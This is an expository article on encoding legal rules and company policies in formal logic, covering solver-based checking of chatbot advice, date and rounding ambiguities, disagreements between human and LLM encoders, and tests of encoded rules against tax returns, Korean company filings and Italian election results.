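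Encoders can also go wrong because an exception does not inherit the conditions of its general rule. In the same tax code, people who earn over $100,000 pay 30%, or 25% if they live in an overseas territory. If the encoder makes living in an overseas territory the only condition for the 25% rate, the rate will also apply to people there who earn $100,000 or less.

Catala calculates a result from the facts of a case and stops if a value it needs is missing. It is not designed to test a claim against incomplete facts. In the park example, someone would have to run the program separately for each number of credits to find the cheaper entry option that the solver found.

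### The repair in defeasible deontic logic

In *defeasible deontic logic*, rules can defeat one another ("defeasible"), and conclusions can be obligations or permissions ("deontic"). Turnip, the language that the research assistants used for Australia's Copyright Act, is based on it. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) defines a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules and a *superiority relation* (>), which records which of two conflicting rules wins. A strict rule (→) always gives its conclusion when its conditions hold. A defeasible rule (⇒) does so unless there is contrary evidence. A defeater (⤳) can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.

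The refund policy needs two defeasible rules and one statement of superiority:

```
noTravel:  flightOperated, ¬travelled ⇒ ¬refund
denied:    deniedBoarding ⇒ refund
denied > noTravel
```

A conclusion that is not already among the facts must have a rule for it whose conditions hold, and every rule for the opposite conclusion must either have a condition that fails or lose to a superior rule. Here the conditions of `denied` hold, and `denied` outranks `noTravel`, the only rule against it, so the passenger is eligible. If the encoder forgets the last line, neither conclusion follows. This omission does less damage than the contradiction in plain logic, where every claim about her comes back "impossible", because other rules, such as those about her baggage, would still give results.

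The three repairs give the same result for this passenger but differ when a fact is missing, as when she writes only that her flight operated and she did not travel.

| Formal language | Airline denied her boarding | She gives no reason | Encoder forgot the exception or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules in an SMT solver | Refund | Could be either ("satisfiable") | Contradiction ("impossible") |
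| Catala | Refund | Stops for lack of a value, unless the encoder set a default | Stops with a conflict error |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Refund | No refund, until someone adds a reason | No conclusion about the refund |

For checking advice, "satisfiable" is the most useful result in the middle column. A chatbot that refuses the refund without asking why the passenger did not travel may be wrong, and the solver's scenarios show what it should have asked. The refusal would pass in defeasible logic, even though one more fact from the passenger could overturn it.

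The abandoned baby is different, because the Act settles what happens when nobody knows who the parents are. Plain logic can keep that presumption if the encoder adds a predicate for "someone has shown the contrary" and the LLM that translates the advice sets that predicate to false when there is no such evidence. For each exception, the encoder therefore has to find out whether a lack of evidence means that the exception does not apply or that the question is still open.

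### Duties, permissions and breaches

Suppose the airline must also pay refunds within seven days. Someone encoding this rule might write that if a passenger is eligible, the airline pays within seven days. When an eligible customer reports that her refund took a month, the facts contradict the rule and the solver returns "impossible", even though she needs the rule precisely because the payment was late. The formula has to say that the airline is obliged to pay within seven days, which can be true even if it pays late.

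Defeasible deontic logic does this by marking a conclusion as an obligation (O) or a permission (P). A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights unless there is a sign permitting them:

```
AtTrafficLight ⇒O ¬UTurn
UTurnSign ⇒P UTurn
```

The permission works as an exception, so where there is a sign, the prohibition no longer follows unless a superior rule restores it. A driver who turns without a sign violates the prohibition, but the facts and the rules remain consistent with each other.

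The symbol ⊗ represents compensation for a breach. In `refundDue ⇒O payWithin7Days ⊗ payInterest`, the airline's primary obligation is to pay within seven days, and it must pay interest if it does not. Under Cristani and colleagues' definition, the duty to pay interest applies only if the primary obligation is in force and there is evidence that the airline breached it. They also mention a looser test, under which failing to establish that the airline paid would be enough. With that test, a customer who did not mention whether her refund had arrived would appear to be entitled to interest.

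An encoder can imitate some of this in plain logic with separate predicates, such as `mustPayRefund` and `refundPaid`. But the logic then has no built-in connection between a duty to pay and a prohibition on paying, so the encoder has to write a rule for every such connection.

### Dates and money

Section 121 gives a widowed home seller the higher cap if, among other conditions, the sale takes place no later than two years after the spouse's death. The deadline is unclear if the spouse died on 29 February. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) shows that common programs calculate such deadlines differently. Two years after 29 February 2004 is 28 February 2006 in Java's date library and 1 March 2006 in Coreutils, a standard set of command-line tools. If a man died on 29 February 2020 and his widow sold their house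 on 1 March 2022, her cap could be $250,000 or $500,000 depending on which tool the programmer used.

Monat and colleagues' method first adds the years and months, which may produce a date that does not exist. In that case, it rounds down to the last day of the month, rounds up to the first day of the next month, or reports an error, as the encoder has specified. It then adds any days, which is never ambiguous. Even with a fixed rounding rule, adding months one at a time can give a different date from adding them all at once. Two months after 31 March is 31 May, but adding one month twice gives 30 May when rounding down and 1 June when rounding up.

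No single convention for calculating dates would suit every law. A French rule of civil procedure rounds deadlines down, some European Community acts count a month as 30 days, and India's Supreme Court held that months vary in length for customs purposes. Where a law doesn't specify a convention, choosing one is a legal interpretation that someone could challenge in court.

Monat and colleagues therefore built a tool that looks for results that depend on date rounding. It can disregard cases where rounding makes no difference. For instance, rounding never affects whether a date plus one month falls on or before 15 March, because a rounded date is always the first or last day of a month. The tool found several ambiguities in a Catala version of France's housing benefit rules.

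Amounts of money need rounding rules too. The solver's exact total for the park visit was $35.3375, which nobody can pay. A visitor with $35.33 could get in only if the park rounds down to a whole cent, and the policy does not specify this.

### Can language models write these rules?

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested eight LLMs on 22 short passages about complaints, taken from Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. Six of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two from DeepSeek (V3 and R1). The final prompt contained step-by-step instructions and three worked examples.

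The researchers scored the output with six questions. One was whether the rules covered everything in the passage, and a "no" halved the passage's score. The other five applied to each rule and covered its syntax, meaning, use of obligation and permission, conditions and predicate names. Once a rule failed a question, it got no credit for the questions that followed.

They also compared some of the output with 52 rules experts had written for the same passages. A full match meant that both the conditions and the conclusion meant the same as in the expert's rule.

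| Set-up | Rules written | Full matches | Share of the model's rules that matched | Share of the experts' rules matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one passage at a time | 47 | 31 | 66% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o with extra training | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

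The extra training used 44 other passages from the same code. Given all the passages at once, GPT-4o was right more often but wrote fewer rules, partly because it merged facts that needed separate rules.

These figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy. A model that correctly split one expert rule into two got credit for only one of them. Some models also encoded a duty towards customers who ask for urgent treatment. This duty is in the text but missing from the experts' version, so the comparison counted it as an error. The models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

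The models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition in this comparison correctly, but they linked passages much less reliably. One clause allows a company to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models created predicates for complying with those other clauses but did not use these predicates when encoding the clauses themselves, so no rule could establish that the company had complied. The problem persisted when the researchers gave the models all the passages together. Listing the earlier predicates in the prompt made the models reuse more of them, but often in the wrong places.

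Horner and colleagues left out the superiority relation because it rarely came up in these passages. Their results therefore don't show whether an LLM would detect that the denied-boarding rule should take priority over the general one.

### What a commercial checker accepts

Amazon's checker has no superiority relation, so encoders have to write each exception into the conditions of the general rule, as in the plain-logic repair. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* advises against trying to give one rule priority over another, because all the rules apply at the same time. For long documents, AWS suggests first having an LLM rewrite the text as if-then rules, but warns that the LLM may drop important exceptions.

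The guide describes a vocabulary of yes-or-no items, numbers and fixed lists of categories. This suits rules on an employee's eligibility for leave better than it suits the Nationality Act. Under the Act, a child's citizenship can depend on a parent's, which may depend on a grandparent's, so the encoder would need separate items for each relative. The guide offers no special notation for obligations or compensation, so encoders have to build these from ordinary predicates. It also advises against exponents, which makes it hard to encode a rule about compound interest over a varying number of years.

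One of the guide's examples represents a submission date as the number of days after the due date, with 0 meaning on time, so the solver never handles calendar dates. If a two-year deadline runs from 29 February and someone files on 1 March, the LLM that translates the advice has to enter either 0 or 1. In doing so, it chooses a rounding convention that the encoded rules don't record. Whoever encodes the rules can avoid this by stating the convention in the vocabulary item's description and having ordinary date software calculate the number.

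A company can work around the lack of priorities between rules in a similar way. It can keep its master copy in a layered form like Catala's, where lawyers can compare each rule with a sentence of the policy. A program can then generate the longer conditions for the solver from that copy. Adding an exception means writing one new rule and deciding which existing rules it overrides.

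## Choosing among readings when encoders disagree

Two people can encode the same sentence in the same formal language and still write rules that decide a case differently. In the park example, the tax could apply to the money a visitor spends or to the whole fee, and the notation does not determine which. Whoever writes the formula has to pick one, and may not notice the choice. Encoding a rule therefore means interpreting it, even when the wording has none of the vague terms or loose lists that make statutes obviously hard to encode.

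### Three coders and the Copyright Act

The Australian experiment with the Copyright Act tested whether encoders write more similar rules if they first agree on their terms. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) gave the three research assistants up to seven and a half hours a week to code. In the first week, each assistant encoded the exceptions in sections 40, 41, 41A and 42 without talking to the others. In the second, they met online for two hours to draft a common list of key terms (the predicates of their encodings), then worked alone again to encode sections 31, 32 and 36, which deal with what copyright covers and what infringes it.

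A program compared the encodings as text. For each pair of coders, it divided the number of shared terms by the average length of their two lists. If one coder had 60 terms, another had 40 and five appeared in both lists, the similarity would be 5 out of 50, or 10%. The program compared rules in a similar way. The researchers then cleaned the encodings by hand and measured again. They standardized capital letters, removed words like "the", put verbs in the present tense and repaired some rules that would not run.

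| Average similarity between pairs of coders | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Much of the gap in the first week had little to do with law, since tidying up alone raised the similarity of terms from about 4% to 40%. In the second week, the coders had 85% of their terms in common but still wrote matching rules less than 40% of the time.

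Some of the remaining differences were matters of style. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. Coders also differed in how finely they split the text, and for the same four sections one defined 47 terms and another 106. Other differences concerned legal meaning. Section 40 lists five matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard, and one of the three coders recorded them as ordinary facts instead of obligations.

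The experiment was small, and its two weeks are hard to compare because the coders worked on different sections each week. Witt and colleagues did this to keep the coders from becoming too familiar with the text, but the second set may have been easier to encode consistently. The coders also had another week of practice. Some of the increase in shared terms was bound to happen because they had just written a list together.

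### Comparing decisions instead of code

The researchers presented preliminary results in a conference paper, *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (2021). Jason Morris, a lawyer who develops tools for encoding legislation, responded in a blog post, *ICAIL 2021* (2021). He objected mainly that similarity of code is the wrong test, because two encodings can look different and still decide every case alike. He also suspected that some of the increase in matching rules merely reflected the shared terms. He would have told the coders how the rules were supposed to behave, let them write the code as they liked, and tested whether it behaved that way.

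Section 31(1)(c) of the Act partly supports his point. It gives the copyright owner an exclusive right over commercial rental of certain works reproduced in a sound recording, but not for a literary work that is a computer program. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the rule. Another wrote a general rule and a separate exception that outranks it. A textual comparison treats these encodings as different, but both grant the right for a song and neither grants it for a program. Their results differ only when nobody has established whether the work is a program. The general rule still grants the right, while the rule with the extra condition does not, because defeasible deontic logic requires a negative condition to be established like any other.

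It would be easy to miss such a case when testing examples by hand, but a solver can search for them. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, illustrate this with an invented rule about personal data. An organization may keep data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule then lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired and that the person has requested erasure, without an "and" or an "or" between them. One encoder decides that either ground is enough, and another that both are necessary. With *b* for the legal basis, *p* for the expired period and *e* for the erasure request, their formulas for when the organization may keep the data are:

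```
Encoding A:  b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)
Encoding B:  b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)
```

The search for dividing cases then works as follows.

1. The solver looks for a combination of facts that makes exactly one of the two formulas true. If there is none, the encodings are logically equivalent and decide every case alike.
2. Otherwise it returns a case, for example one with a legal basis, an expired period and no request.
3. The program tries removing each fact in turn, and leaves it out if the encodings would still be certain to disagree. Here it has to keep all three. Without a legal basis, for instance, both encodings forbid keeping the data.
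4. The program excludes the cases it has already covered and asks the solver for another, until there are no more.

In this example, the encodings disagree in two cases, each with one ground applying and the other not. A language model then turns a case into a story. A hospital holds a patient's records on a statutory basis, the retention period expired last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. Under encoding A the hospital may not keep the records, but under encoding B it may. A lawyer can tell which answer is right without reading either formula.

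Vernie and Grabmair applied the method to ten provisions of EU law, including articles of the GDPR, the AI Act and the directive on unfair contract terms. Nine LLMs from nine companies each encoded every provision, giving 36 pairs of encodings per provision and 360 in total. Because the models chose their own vocabularies, the researchers used one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, to identify which parts of the encodings stood for the same legal concept. They set aside 56 pairs that had too little in common for a useful comparison. About half of the remaining 304 were logically equivalent over the concepts they shared.

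Morris was therefore right that encodings written differently can decide cases alike. But the other half of the pairs disagreed about at least one combination of facts. The structure of the encodings would not have shown how much they disagreed, because the number of dividing cases had almost no correlation (+0.09) with how much of the two encodings could be compared. The program listed between one and 58,283 dividing cases for each of these pairs.

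The rate of disagreement also varied by model. Encodings by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the other model's in 71% of its pairs, compared with 32% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Vernie and Grabmair warn against using these rates to rank the models by quality, since a model that disagrees with all the others may be right.

The figure of one half is also approximate because the comparison covers only the concepts that both encodings contain. If one encoding distinguishes two ways of requesting erasure and the other has a single term for a request, the method treats the request as one fact and cannot detect a disagreement about what counts as a request. The researchers also had no answer key for checking how concepts were matched. They chose Claude because its matches were the most consistent over repeated runs, but noticed that it still missed some. The method may also report disagreements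 that could not arise in practice, because the solver treats the shared conditions as independent and some dividing cases may combine facts that could never occur together.

### An even split over the AI Act

In one case, encoders disagreed about police use of software that infers people's race from their faces. Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that categorize individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions or certain other traits. Under an exception, the prohibition "does not cover any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", to which the legislators added "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

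The part after "or" could be a separate exception, which would let police categorize biometric data however they obtained it, or the words "lawfully acquired" could limit the whole exception. In the test scenario, a fictional company, SecureBio, sells national police forces a system that infers race from face shape. The system is prohibited under the encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3, but not under those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5. The ninth model's encoding did not contain this choice.

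People also disagree about the clause. Vernie and Grabmair report, without taking a side, that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while the civil-society organization AlgorithmWatch argues that the wording supports a narrower reading.

Suppose a chatbot tells SecureBio that it may sell the system. A solver checking this advice would return "valid" under GPT-5.4's encoding and "invalid" under Claude's, and its calculation would be correct both times. A majority vote among the models would not help, because the vote is tied.

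The scenario specifies that the system is not used to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets, but it does not specify whether the police acquired their data lawfully, which matters on the narrower reading. An LLM wrote the scenarios, and the researchers did not separately check how well these matched the solver's cases. A reviewer should therefore see the list of facts behind each scenario as well as the scenario.

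### Errors that comparison cannot find

Comparing encodings reveals only where they differ, so it misses any mistake that all the encoders make. Vernie and Grabmair found an example in Article 3 of the directive on unfair contract terms, which protects consumers against unfair terms they did not individually negotiate. A term always counts as not individually negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence it. A business that claims to have negotiated a standard term has to prove it.

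In the scenario, a gym manager signing up a new member, Maria, makes up a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. Maria has no chance to change the clause, and the manager cannot prove that they negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's encoding treats the clause as fair because it counts a clause as unfair only if the gym both drafted it in advance and failed to prove negotiation. The encodings by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 treat it as unfair because either condition is enough, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

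However, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 both mistakenly made advance drafting part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, when the directive gives it only as one case in which a term counts as non-negotiated. Comparing the two encodings could not reveal this mistake because both contained it. The nine models had seen only the text of each article, without official guidance or court decisions, so they were likely to share misunderstandings that those sources would have corrected. A high confidence score in Amazon's checker has a similar weakness, because it is based on agreement among LLMs.

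People also make errors they don't notice. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The provision lists debts that remain after bankruptcy, including debts for fraud, domestic support such as alimony, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment, since one person may owe both alimony and a student loan.

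Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from each kind of team. Two computer scientists on one team concluded that a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan. One remarked that this didn't seem right, but they took it to be what the text meant. The participants did not recognize the errors in their tools. Because 13 tools were wrong, the majority would have been a poor guide to the law, at least on this point.

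Adding a lawyer did not help much because the two partners divided the work sharply. The law students did far more research than the computer scientists (a median of 31 minutes against 7) and mostly used proper legal databases. They then explained the law to their partners, who wrote the code. In half of the pairs the law student took no part in testing it, and a lawyer who only explains a rule cannot know how the programmer interpreted it. The participants had only a few hours and no experience of building legal software, so Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large companies with long development times.

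### Choices inside the questions

An encoder can also change a rule through the facts that a program requires as input. France's housing benefits go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, wanted to compare the official software with the law. They could not use its code because the national family benefits agency had published the older of its two programs in a form they found unreadable and had not published the newer one. They therefore encoded the law themselves in Catala, a language Merigoux helped create. A lawyer and a programmer worked side by side for 50 hours, and further research and programming took another 120. The team turned 106 pages of legal texts into about 7,000 lines of code.

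The researchers compared the official application form with their own version and noticed choices in it. The form asks for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this makes the calculation easier. It simplifies the options for family situation in a way that could confuse applicants. It may also overlook a borderline case that would favour the applicant. *Rules, Computation and Politics* (2023), by the same researchers, classifies such unnoticed choices as imprecision, simplification or invisibilization.

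A solver would not find these problems by checking the official rules against themselves. If the form has no option for someone's family situation, she has to choose one that doesn't fit, and the program then calculates her benefit correctly from the wrong fact. The same can happen when an LLM translates advice using a fixed vocabulary. Reviewers therefore have to compare both the vocabulary and the rules with the law.

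The published law also contained errors. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of figures. The researchers reported both mistakes, and the government corrected them in July 2022. Until then, an encoder could copy the wrong amount or silently replace it with one the government had not yet published.

### Who may settle a reading

A company can usually decide how to read its own policy, and the decision should not be left to the programmer or LLM that noticed the ambiguity. If the park's managers say that "the final expense" means the money a visitor pays, the encoder can adopt that reading. This works best for future customers, because someone who has already bought a ticket may dispute the company's reading, and EU law resolves doubts about a written consumer term in the consumer's favour.

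Statutes are harder, because the body that encodes or applies one usually doesn't have the final say over its meaning. Under the leading Australian case, a court looks for the meaning the legislature is taken to have intended. This is ordinarily the grammatical meaning, but the context, the purpose of the law or the consequences of a literal reading may lead the court to a different one. Witt and colleagues therefore could not say definitively how well their encoded rules matched the Copyright Act.

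Morris thinks this gives the courts too large a role. In *ICAIL 2021*, he points out that officials enforce laws all the time before any court has interpreted them. In his view, courts exist to resolve disagreements about what a law means, and a reading nobody disputes is authoritative enough without a ruling.

Morris's argument is persuasive for most of a rulebook, since nobody needs a judge to confirm that "more than 12 months" excludes an employee with 11. But it depends on people having had a real chance to disagree. In Australia, the government's "robodebt" system used automated data-matching to raise hundreds of thousands of mistaken welfare debts, which led to a class-action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The practice was unlawful even though officials had been applying the rules that way. In France, even the ministries that supervise the benefits agency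 had no access to its code, and when the agency said it could not implement a rule, the ministries rewrote it. A reading can last for years in such a system because the people who might object never see it.

Even after courts have ruled, the answer may depend on where a person lives. American judges use two main tests for "undue hardship". Most federal appeals courts follow the *Brunner* test, under which a debtor must prove that she could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying the loans, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that she has made good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in the First and Eighth Circuits, which include Boston and St. Louis, instead weigh all the circumstances, an approach Escher and colleagues describe as more lenient. An encoder should include the debtor's location in the vocabulary as a fact and let it determine which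 test applies, rather than choose one test for everyone.

The AI Act's exception for law enforcement is even less settled. The Commission's guidelines carry weight but do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on what the exception means. The Court may not consider it until someone brings a dispute, and SecureBio would have to decide before then whether to sell its system.

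### Recording one reading

The simplest way to handle an ambiguity is to choose a reading and write it down. This works well when a company policy's owner has decided what it means, or when the relevant court has interpreted a statute. The record should include the original sentence, the reading chosen, the alternatives rejected, and who decided and why. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani placed each piece of code next to the legal text it encodes, in a single 285-page document, so that a lawyer could compare them. If a court later rejects a reading, the record shows which rules to change. The report should state the reading next to any verdict that depends on it, because the verdict alone doesn't show which reading was used.

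When nobody has settled which reading is correct, encoding the stricter one may be sensible for SecureBio, which could break the law by relying on a broad exception, but it would be a mistake for a person seeking debt relief. Escher and colleagues found that the teams' tools tended to make the law on undue hardship harsher than it is. A debtor who receives such advice may keep owing her loans because she never asks a court to cancel them.

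### Running several readings

A solver can also work with more than one reading at once. The encoder adds a yes-or-no item to the vocabulary for each disputed point and makes each reading depend on it. For the park's tax, this could look as follows:

```
(=> taxOnMoneySpent       (= tax (* 0.1 moneySpent)))
(=> (not taxOnMoneySpent) (= tax (* 0.1 admissionFee)))
```

If nobody gives `taxOnMoneySpent` a value, a claim is valid only if it follows under both readings. The claim that the senior with $35.40 cannot enter is therefore only "satisfiable", and the query returns a scenario in which the tax applies to the money spent and she buys 15 credits. Fixing the value and running the query once for each reading gives "satisfiable" if the tax applies to the money spent and "valid" if it applies to the whole fee. These separate runs are necessary because "satisfiable" on the combined query could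 mean either that a fact is missing or that the meaning is in dispute. They also show whether the premises contradict one of the readings, which the combined query can hide.

The LLM that translates the advice must not be able to set this item. It might otherwise treat the chatbot's assumption about the tax as one of the customer's facts, and so settle the dispute in the chatbot's favour.

This helps because most ambiguities don't change the answer in most cases. In the park example, the cheapest low-season visit for a senior costs $35.34 if the tax applies to the money spent and $35.75 if it applies to the whole fee. On the assumptions made earlier, whether she can enter depends on the reading only if she has between $35.34 and $35.74. The park can give everyone else a firm answer before it decides what its policy means.

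But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten independent ambiguities with two readings each give 1,024 versions of the rules. Layman Allen and Charles Saxon found 48 readings, some much stronger than others, in a single two-sentence provision. The yes-or-no items let the solver check all the combinations in one query, but a person still has to decide which readings are defensible enough to include. Few claims will be valid under every grammatically possible reading, but a list limited to the readings that several LLMs proposed may omit the one a court would adopt.

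### Referring the case

When the defensible readings give different results for the case at hand, and nobody involved has the authority to choose between them, the system should refer the question to a person. This applies to SecureBio's case. The most useful referral presents the case that divides the readings, with the disputed sentence, the facts and the result under each reading. The chatbot should also explain to the company that whether it may sell the system depends on an unsettled point about the exception for law enforcement, rather than telling it that the sale is allowed.

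Referral is slow and needs people with the right expertise, so a system that referred every ambiguous rule would save little work. Running the readings first limits referrals to the cases that need them. The park would need to ask its managers only about seniors within that 41-cent range, and their answer would settle the point for all later visitors. A lawyer's answer to SecureBio would be more provisional. The encoder could record it as the current reading, with the lawyer's name and the date, but should keep the alternative until a court decides.

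## Testing encoded rules against real decisions and later law

A record of the chosen readings shows what the encoder meant, but the rules can still give the wrong result. Someone may have copied an amount incorrectly, forgotten an exception or misread a sentence that nobody thought ambiguous. Comparing encodings won't reveal a mistake they share, so the encoder also needs to check the rules against answers from outside the encodings.

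### Where the answers can come from

Researchers usually grade encoded rules against answers written by someone who read the same law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, warns that the rules can then score well by matching that person's interpretation, even if it is wrong. Other benchmarks are more independent, but each can miss errors.

| Yardstick | What agreement shows | What it can miss |
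|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test cases | The rules give the results that the author of the tests expects | Misreadings that the author shares, and situations nobody thought of |
| Official calculator | The rules match the official program on as many invented cases as one likes | Errors in the calculator, and cases it doesn't cover |
| Completed returns | The rules match a finished calculation, often line by line | Rare situations, and mistakes in the returns |
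| Records of real outcomes | The rules match how officials, companies or citizens applied the law | Practice that is itself unlawful, and facts missing from the record |

Comparing encoded rules with an official calculator can miss an error in the calculator if no test case triggers it. The creators of Catala encoded France's family benefits and found no differences between their results and those of the government's online simulator. They then read the simulator's source code, which is public as part of a project called OpenFisca, and noticed that it lacked an exemption. The income cap for these benefits does not apply to families with one child in the overseas territories. Their test households evidently included no family of this kind. OpenFisca corrected the code after they reported the error. *Closing the Loop* places the error in the benefits agency's production software, but it was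 in the simulator's code.

### Correcting tax forms cell by cell

Completed tax returns can help correct an encoding as well as test it. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had LLMs encode US tax forms using the official line-by-line instructions.

1. A program extracts every line, or cell, from a form and creates an empty function for it.
2. An LLM reads the instructions and writes the calculation for each cell.
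3. The system runs these functions on practice returns for which it has the correct value of every cell.
4. If a cell's value is wrong, the LLM rewrites the function for that cell. The system repeats the run until all the values match.
5. The researchers freeze the program and test it on other returns, written by accountants, that played no part in the corrections.

They compared this with leaving the first attempt uncorrected and with more general debugging, in which the model revises the program without being pointed to particular cells. The table gives the share of test returns in which every cell was right.

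| Model and tax year | First attempt | General debugging | Cell-by-cell correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, 2024 | 100% | 86.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6, 2025 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, 2024 | 29.4% | 72.5% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, 2025 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2024 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2025 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |

Encoding the forms was clearly helpful. When GPT-6 filled in the 2025 returns directly, with web access, it got only 66% of them right. This comparison is approximate because the percentages are consistent with 50 returns for the direct answers but 40 for the encoded forms. The benefit of correcting cell by cell is less consistent. GPT-5.5 did badly on the 2024 forms mainly because it never got the refund line right, so every return with a refund was wrong.

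Even a perfect score covers only the situations in the test returns. One cell calculates the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes. For most taxpayers the limit in 2025 is $40,000, but it falls by 30 cents for each dollar of income above $500,000, to a minimum of $10,000. A function that left out this reduction would pass every test in which the taxpayer's income was below $500,000. The 51 test returns for 2024 used 98.6% of the cells but only 73.1% of the branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take.

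Han and colleagues therefore also looked for mathematical proofs, which cover every possible input. They took 50 cells at random from Claude Opus 5.5's program and compared each with the same cell in a reference program. They proved that 43 cells always have the same value in both programs. The other seven differed for at least some taxpayers. Claude's program was wrong in six of them, so 12% of the sampled cells had errors, although about 98% of the values that Claude's programs calculated for the test returns were correct. The seventh error was in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 when the instructions specify $200,000.

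All of these tests measure agreement with the tax authority's forms and instructions, which have less legal authority than the statute. If a form misstates the law, a perfect encoding of the form repeats the mistake.

### Korean companies and the rule at the foot of the decree

Bae's main test checked encoded rules against companies' own applications of a law. In South Korea, small and medium enterprises (SMEs) get advantages in tax, finance and public procurement, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they are SMEs. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements, made by 1,677 companies for the financial years 2015 to 2023, and compared them with the results of a hand-written program that applies the legal test for SME status.

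In 2015, Korea stopped judging a company's size by its employees and capital and set revenue ceilings instead. A transitional provision let companies that had been SMEs under the old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018. This provision is in the addenda at the end of the decree, not in the main text. Adding it to Bae's program raised agreement with the statements for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%.

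Over all nine years, the full program's results matched 89.1% of the statements. Some of the disagreements have causes other than misreadings. Bae examined a sample of 60 and estimated that about a third involved requirements on a company's independence from larger groups, which the program leaves out. About another quarter involved companies that had probably used up a grace period before the data began. Companies may also have made mistakes in their statements, which nobody audits.

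The records also provided evidence on a disputed reading of the transitional provision. Companies that outgrow the limits normally keep SME status for a three-year grace period, but the provision does not make clear whether the companies it protected could also have this grace period after the protection ended in 2018. The two readings give different results for 189 statements. In 130 of them the company stated that it was not an SME, which fits the reading without a further grace period, and in 59 it stated that it was.

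Bae gives the 130 companies that gave up SME status more weight than their number suggests, because giving it up loses a company money, so they had probably thought about the rule. Nearly all the companies on the other side had copied their sentence from earlier reports. But the result was sensitive to errors in the data. The split was close before an audit corrected some of the labels a program had extracted from the reports. No court or ministry has decided the question.

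Bae also had LLMs write the program. Given exactly the right provisions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash produced rules that agreed with Bae's own program in 98.9% of cases but with the companies' statements in only 89.0%. A developer who graded the model only against their own reading of the provisions would have reported near-perfect accuracy.

### An election that fits more than one reading

The Italian electoral law shows how much a match with an official result can prove. Italy elects 245 of its 400 deputies in proportion to votes. A national calculation fixes how many of these seats each coalition or separate party receives, and the electoral office then distributes them among 27 constituencies. If a party's votes in a constituency entitle it to 2.68 seats, for example, it gets two, and the constituency's leftover seats go to the parties with the largest fractions, except those that have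 already reached their national total.

The law does not specify when to check who has "already" reached it. Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, programmed three readings, which an earlier analysis had identified, and ran them on the votes from the 2022 election:

- **Reading A** completes one constituency before starting the next and checks the national totals along the way.
- **Reading B** gives out the whole-number seats everywhere, then goes through the constituencies again for the leftover seats, checking along the way.
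- **Reading C** gives out the whole-number seats everywhere, checks the totals once, gives out all the leftover seats and finally takes seats back from any party that has too many.

In Sardinia, for example, reading C initially gives the last leftover seat to the Five Star Movement, which has a fraction of 0.678. Under reading A, that party and the next in line have already reached their national totals, so the seat goes to the centre-left coalition, whose fraction is 0.006.

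Reading C gave the same winner as the official result in 389 of the 391 seats that Coppola modelled. The other two were among four seats that a parliamentary committee was investigating, one of them because the official minutes gave two different sets of percentages. With the constituencies in the official order, reading A replaced four of reading C's deputies with four others but gave every party the same number of seats. Reading B left two seats that no rule in the text could fill.

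The match is good evidence that officials used reading C, and their manuals describe the same procedure. It is weaker evidence that the law requires reading C, partly because other readings can give the same result. Under reading A, the result depends on the order of the constituencies, which the law does not fix. Coppola tried 1,000 random orders, and 74 gave exactly the same deputies as reading C. A program using reading A with one of those 74 orders would have matched the official result just as well.

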